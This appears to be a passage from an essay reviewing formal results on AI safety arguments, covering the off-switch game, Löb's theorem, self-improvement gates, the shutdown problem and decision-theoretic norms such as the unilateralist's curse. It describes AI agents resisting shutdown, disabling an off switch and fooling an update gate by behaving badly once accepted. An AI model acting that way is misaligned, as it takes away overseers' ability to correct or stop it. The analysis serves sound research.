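### Will an uncertain AI let people switch it off?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that an AI should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what they are. It would then have a reason to leave its off-switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch reveals something about those preferences. Russell considers this an important step towards AI that people can prove is beneficial.

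In the off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. He believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

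The general theorem assumes that the human approves an action exactly when it doesn't harm her. If U is the action's value to her, deferring is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That is never less than the robot can get by acting or switching off, and it is more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The assumption about approval turned out to matter a great deal. Suppose Rob is fairly confident, and thinks the value is between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Now let Alice give the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she misjudges what she wants. Asking is then worth

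0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. If Rob is more confident still, an even smaller error rate is enough to make him book without asking.

Neth adds that the robot must value information. A theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to know, and updating correctly can require more computation than any real machine has. *The Off-Switch Game* had described another gap, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the point. If the robot can learn the same facts elsewhere, it may disable the switch, find out what people want, and then decide.

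Later formal work confirms the claim under demanding added assumptions. Uncertainty still helps in some models. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty isn't always enough.

### Does Löb's theorem stop an AI trusting its successor?

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft, which started MIRI's research on tiling. In the problem, an AI that acts only when it can prove an action is safe tries to build a more capable successor with the same rule and axioms.

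1. The AI can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.
2. They share their axioms, so the AI has to prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" for every sentence in its own system.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this for every sentence could prove every sentence, including false ones.

The AI can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation will then be able to prove less than the one before.

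In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others found a way around part of the problem by replacing proof with probability. They showed that a system can have correct beliefs about its own probabilities to within any margin of error greater than zero. Their proof shows that such beliefs exist but doesn't give a practical way to compute them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls the escape partial.

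The obstacle is real for agents that act only on proof, so the claim is confirmed under that added assumption. The assumption doesn't hold for today's AI systems or for the updateless agents in the 2025 tiling theorems, which choose by comparing expected utilities.

A related limit applies to systems that developers do build. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate that accepts or rejects each update an AI proposes to itself. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else, because a proposed program can run the gate on itself, then behave badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that requires proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones.

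Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for what the gate has time to observe. Suppose an AI can do ten tasks, all too slowly for the gate's time limit. Each update makes it fast enough at one more task and unable to do another. After five updates, the gate's score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the AI can do has fallen from 10 to 5.

### Why the record looks so good

These four arguments bring the total to seventeen claims. Nine were confirmed under added assumptions, three were revised and five are still unformalised. All twelve claims with a formal result survived in some form. The delays between these four arguments and their formal results add little information, because the theorem about expected utility came before the argument that used it, the first power-seeking theorem took seven years, and the other two claims appeared with their proofs.

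All twelve formalised claims survived, but a perfect survival rate is suspicious, and much of it is explained by people formalising the easy claims first. For example, Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a standard result from 1953. The five unformalised claims each lack a definition of some central term, such as blackmail or the order in which agents think about each other, and a claim whose terms are hard to define may be confused. If all five proved false, the survival rate would fall to twelve in seventeen, or about 71 percent.

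Researchers can also choose definitions that make a theorem confirm the intuition. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who warns that if you define power as the ability to pursue your ends without cost, power is useful by definition. Turner and colleagues defend their measure of power partly by arguing that it gives intuitive answers where an older measure doesn't. That is a sensible way to choose a definition, but it makes the theorem's agreement with intuition weaker evidence. Unwelcome results, such as the proof that two CUPODs defect or Tarsney's proof that no measure of power ranks everything, are more informative.

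Almost any claim holds under some assumption, so a defender can often turn a refutation into a confirmation by adding one. This makes refutation a rare verdict. Neth describes the resulting dilemma for AI safety, in which strong assumptions give interesting guarantees about agents that may never exist, while little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more agents.

A theorem may also confirm a different claim from the one people acted on. Thorstad notes that an agent with more power, in Turner's sense, is just better placed to achieve its goals, and the goal might be to save whales. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, makes this kind of mismatch easier to spot by listing the conditions his theorems require. He proves, for example, that under certain conditions an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it. Anyone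 designing an agent that leaves the button alone must find a condition it can violate, and a sceptic can ask whether real AIs would satisfy them all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks the sceptic's question, and whether the theorem supports the larger claim that shutdown will be catastrophically difficult.

Computer checking removes doubt about whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, but someone still has to compare those definitions with what the original post said. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that programs like FairBot cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) obtains Critch's version of the result for a particular proof system, without assuming the efficiency properties that Critch relied on.

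## What norms should govern acting before a proof exists?

Among the claims that were later proved, the median wait for a proof was six years. People who had to pick a research topic, or decide whether to delete a forum post, could not wait that long. Several writers have proposed rules for acting in the meantime, though most were writing about other subjects, such as charity or the safety of physics experiments. The rules sometimes conflict, and two of them lead to opposite conclusions about cooperating with distant agents.

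### Hedging between theories

Suppose you think CDT is probably right but aren't sure. MacAskill argued in 2016 that you should consider how much is at stake under each theory, as well as how likely each is to be right, instead of simply following CDT.

In one of his examples, a predictor who never errs puts a million doses of a cure in an opaque box if she expects you to take only that box. A transparent box holds a stick of gum. Under CDT your choice only determines whether you get the gum, while under EDT a million lives depend on it, so taking one box seems sensible. Now suppose she would put the gum in the opaque box along with the million doses, and the transparent box holds another million doses. EDT still favours taking one box, but only for the gum, while CDT favours taking both to save a million lives, so taking both seems sensible. Neither theory alone gives both verdicts.

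MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager* (2021), conclude that an altruist should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose and the opaque box holds ten or none, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Each dose saves a life. Under EDT, the expected number of lives saved is:

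- opaque box only: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- both boxes: 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1

Under EDT, taking one box therefore saves 8.8 more lives than taking both. Under CDT, taking both boxes always saves one more life. If you weight these figures by your confidence in each theory, you take one box if you think EDT is more than about 10 percent likely to be right.

That threshold falls when other people's choices are correlated with yours. If you give EDT only a 1 percent chance, its weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088, against 0.99 for CDT. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as high to match CDT's. Eleven exact copies of you facing the same choice would raise them enough to favor taking one box, as would slightly more than 1,025 people who are each one percentage point more likely to take one box if you do. None of these people affects the stakes under CDT, because you can't cause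 their choices.

The worry is that the largest stakes then decide everything. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. If one in a million of those people faced such a choice, and their choices had the same weak link to yours, a one-in-a-billion chance that EDT is right would be about enough for the wager to favor EDT. In an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite amounts of value, any chance above zero would be enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess risks, discusses a similar objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if tiny probabilities count, someone can forbid almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. The paper's answer is that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Defenders of the wager can't give that answer, because the wager is meant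 to work even when the probability is tiny.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the stakes aren't always higher under EDT. If your evil twin faces the same choice and will give half as much to a charity that undoes your good work, the stakes under EDT are halved. But they think such cases are rare. They also acknowledge a regress, since anyone unsure about decision theory should be unsure about how to handle that uncertainty. They leave open whether people ought to hedge at all.

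For evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), if we hedged between decision theories, it would hardly matter which one is correct. An altruist who was 99 percent sure of CDT would still have to act as EDT recommends. But hedging wouldn't determine what EDT recommends, which in Treutlein's model depends on how much her choices reveal about people with different values.

### Limiting what one argument can decide

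In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator, proposes limiting how much an uncertain argument can affect a decision. Someone using sequence thinking builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows, so a single huge number can settle the decision. Someone using cluster thinking looks at the choice from several angles, including expert opinion and how similar plans have turned out, and limits each angle's influence according to how well they expect it to survive further investigation. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than if the figure were 10.

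His main reason is that one bad step can ruin a long argument. The economist Robin Hanson defends cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions, each of which he considers 50 to 80 percent likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives a result between 0.1 and 11 percent. But if one of the ten should have been one in 100,000, the result would be about one in a million at best. An overlooked condition would lower it further.

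Lowering an estimate a little to allow for mistakes may not help, because the person making the adjustment may be the source of the mistakes. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who has found a persuasive argument for jumping from a height. That person needs a rule that no such argument can override.

Karnofsky himself gives the best objection, which is that ideas that later prove important often look like naive chains of logic at first. He had resisted some of them, including views about global catastrophic risks that he came to accept. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, and recommends using it to explore ideas and using cluster thinking to make the final choice. Promoting a new idea openly lets other people test and improve it, while quietly acting on it may do more harm than good.

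On this advice, researchers should have published ECL and looked for flaws in it, and donors should have moved little money on the strength of it. This is close to what happened. The wager implies the opposite, but Karnofsky's rule seems better here because the enormous numbers behind the wager come from the kind of reasoning that is in doubt. However, if EDT is right and the correlations are real, cautious donors gave up most of the good they could have done.

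### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put a number on the doubt instead of setting a cap. Let X be a disaster and A the claim that some argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is unsound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk.

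Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would create a dangerous form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 percent. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far, but anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

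Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though no argument that dropping it is safe can be perfect. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Many acausal threats cancel in the same way. If nobody can describe a distant AI in any detail, an AI that punishes people for helping it is about as plausible as one that punishes them for refusing.

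Their formula would have helped in the 2018 exchange about whether MIRI should move effort away from decision theory. Cohen gave an aligned superintelligent CDT agent a more than 99 percent chance of success. Suppose this estimate was conditional on his argument being sound, that the argument was 90 percent likely to be sound, and that the agent would fail half the time if the argument was flawed. The chance of failure is then 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent, or 5.9 percent, about six times what he allowed. The formula also weakens Yudkowsky's side, because anyone nearly certain that the CDT agent would be exploited should have become less certain after allowing for possible flaws in the $9.99 argument. Both corrections favour doing some research on decision theory without delaying all other work until it is finished.

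Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 1 percent chance that both are flawed. Cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code has some support of this kind, since programs can reach it either by searching for proofs or by simulating each other.

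### Acts you can undo

When the argument for an action may be wrong, it helps to be able to reverse the action. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, looks for principles that limit the damage when the person following them is mistaken. Where a failure would be unrecoverable, he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. He doesn't think calculated benefits of 1.1 times the harm can justify a serious risk to other people. Benefits of ten times the harm might, if those doing the calculation are confident they haven't made a tenfold error.

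Kokotajlo resolved early on to be updateless and was later glad he couldn't make the resolution binding, which is a good case for this rule. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to make such a resolution binding, even if it was a mistake.

But in this field, people often want a commitment because nobody can undo it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who can still turn the wheel deters no one. Waiting can also lock out options, which worries the Center on Long-Term Risk. The rule is therefore more useful for choosing what to believe or study than for negotiating. A negotiator can still ask for a commitment that expires or has a stated exception, though this gives up some deterrence.

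### When anyone in a group can act

A harmful act may also go ahead because just one person in a group thinks it is good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considering groups whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act without the others' consent.

In their model, nobody is biased or selfish. Each person's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the act worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 percent. With five, it is 58 percent.

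Bostrom and colleagues propose that people become less willing to act alone. People can share their reasons, hold a vote, follow existing rules, or imagine how a vote would go when holding one is impractical. They don't have to change their minds, hence the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." The danger is greatest when nobody can reverse the act. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, adds that the unilateralist's curse is not inherent to all agents. In Bostrom and colleagues' own model, people who know about the curse can correct for it without talking to each other, by requiring a higher estimated value before they act.

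Roko's post fits the model because any of the people who had thought of the argument could have published it, and only one of them had to judge that worthwhile. On this principle, he should first have asked a few others privately. Yudkowsky's ban also fits, because the curse applies when one person can block something too. He judged the danger to be high, and his ban stopped everyone on the site from discussing the argument for years. But Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to existing institutions, and a forum's moderators are one, so the ban doesn't clearly violate the principle.

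Critics of the principle appeal to history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists people who did good by defying those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that social pressure already discourages independent action enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have made the past worse, but suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures. The objection is strong against a general habit of deference but weaker against asking a few informed people before an irreversible step, which takes little effort.

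### Understanding first

MIRI's rule was to resolve confusion about decision theory before building powerful AI. Its researchers thought that people should not design a powerful machine to find the best decision until they could say what makes a decision best.

Saunders gives some support to this view by ranking the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof comes first, though he thinks it is unavailable for AI because nobody knows how to state the risks mathematically. A theory exact enough to estimate the risk comes second, followed by a safety argument that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests. Between these and "vibes", which come last, he separates developers who find a dangerous behaviour and understand its cause from those who only patch the behaviour. He considers patching unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, because developers who don't understand a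 fault can't tell how many similar ones remain.

If someone had built UDT 1.0, Dai's 2009 algorithm, into an AI and later noticed its mistake in the coin case, a special rule for coins would have fixed that case but not the two-button case. UDT 1.1 removed the cause of both mistakes, and waiting for it would have taken about six months.

The best objection to MIRI's rule is that other problems have taken much longer. After fifteen years of work, the field still had no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, and companies had built powerful systems without one. Developers can also make a limited system safer without an ideal theory, for example by preventing it from changing its own code. Yudkowsky accepted that such restrictions might be enough for a first system, although he thought people needed to understand the theory to choose the right restrictions.

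The rule makes most sense when applied to particular parts of a design. Nobody should deliberately install a decision theory whose central term is undefined. The rule doesn't require developers to stop building systems that contain no explicit decision theory, and few would have complied with one that did.

### A precedent from mathematics

Mathematicians had a similar dispute in the early 1990s, when theoretical physicists were bringing them striking claims supported by intuition instead of proof. Jaffe and Quinn compared proof in mathematics to experiment in science in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993). String theorists had few experiments to correct them, but they had found mathematicians who could check their claims instead. People who reason about distant civilisations have no experiments to correct them, so they need such checks at least as much.

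Jaffe and Quinn thought unproved claims did most harm when people presented them as established, because the credit was then already taken and other researchers had little reason to supply the missing proof. In one of their examples, two respected mathematicians announced a result about phase transitions in 1973. Jaffe and two colleagues waited two years for the proof, then resumed their own work on the problem and eventually proved the result in two ways. The original pair later retracted their announcement.

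They proposed "truth in advertising", under which authors without a complete proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", preferably with a warning in the title, and should leave much of the credit for whoever supplies the proof. This can work well, as it has for the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers. For more than a century, mathematicians have known that it is unproved and have published results of the form "if it is true, then so is this", so readers can see which results depend on it.

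One of the mathematicians they criticised was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional shapes without fully publishing the proof. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that he had a proof, but few people had the background to follow it, and he had spent years explaining it in notes to about 1,200 readers. He thought mathematicians should aim to advance human understanding rather than to produce theorems. A complete proof can also discourage further work. Earlier in his career, Thurston had quickly proved and published the main results in another field, and people left it, partly because they found his papers forbidding and partly because they saw little credit left to win.

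Others objected to the idea of rules. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that authors should distinguish proof from intuition, but he found Jaffe and Quinn too authoritarian and warned that new subjects need a looser style at first. In the same collection, the historian Jeremy Gray noted that labels don't catch honest mistakes, because an author who wrongly believes she has a proof will call her claim a theorem. Armand Borel trusted mathematics to correct itself. It usually does, but the correction can take years, which is too late for someone who has already acted. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, explained that their rules were meant for work presented as mathematics.

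Jaffe and Quinn's labelling rule would have changed how MIRI presented FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted in the text that they couldn't define the theory's key operator, but they subtitled the paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality". The rule would have put a warning in the title and given much of the credit to whoever defined logical counterfactuals. Kokotajlo labelled his claims about commitment races as tentative, but they still changed his priorities. So an honest label doesn't prevent people from acting, though it does tell readers how much checking remains.

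### When proofs become cheap

Most of these rules date from when only people could prove hard theorems. AI systems can now prove and check them too, so proof takes less effort. In this field, a machine-checked proof that programs like FairBot cooperate dates from 2026.

Thurston expected that putting all of mathematics into a form computers can check would be very hard, largely because a formal library needs a huge number of compatible definitions. He joked about international standards commissions to settle them. Definitions are easier to choose in a subject whose experts already agree on what their terms mean. The classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, fills 15,000 journal pages by Jaffe and Quinn's estimate, but the people working on it agreed on what a finite simple group was.

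Researchers have no such agreement about blackmail, or about which of two agents "moved first" when each was predicting the other. Someone has to decide what a definition should capture before anyone can use it in a proof. Ord and colleagues' analysis of error shows why this limits the value of making proofs easier to produce. They split the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that its background theory is adequate, that its model fits the case, and that its calculations are correct. If these are 90, 80 and 99 percent, their product is about 71 percent. A perfect proof checker would raise the last figure to 100 percent, but the product to only 72 percent.

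Easier proofs can still help people choose definitions. A researcher who proposes a definition of blackmail can find out much sooner what follows from it, and drop it if it makes every hard bargain a threat. But researchers can also more easily try many sets of assumptions and publish the one that confirms a favourite claim. This is a real danger, since most of the verdicts so far are "confirmed under added assumptions". Researchers could reduce it by writing down their definitions and assumptions before they ask for a proof, and by reporting the versions that failed.

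The case for acting before a proof exists is now weaker for claims that someone has already stated exactly, because the wait for a proof is likely to be shorter, but it has changed little for claims that nobody has defined. Different labels for the two kinds of claim would help, since "conjecture" suggests that only the proof is missing.

The limited evidence suggests that AI systems are less reliable at the conceptual part. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its 2026 agenda that current models were "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though they helped with some tasks. This was the researchers' impression from using the models, not a measured result. Models do far better when the concepts are settled, as with the skill questions about Newcomblike problems, which they can answer without inventing a definition.

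The Center is building a benchmark to measure the difference, meant to show which research tasks a model can do from start to finish and at which steps in the others it should check with a person. The Center also expects that judging the models' work may remain a bottleneck as the models improve, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to leave decision theory to AI. Even if a computer can check whether a proof follows from a definition of blackmail, people still have to judge whether the definition describes the threats they were worried about.
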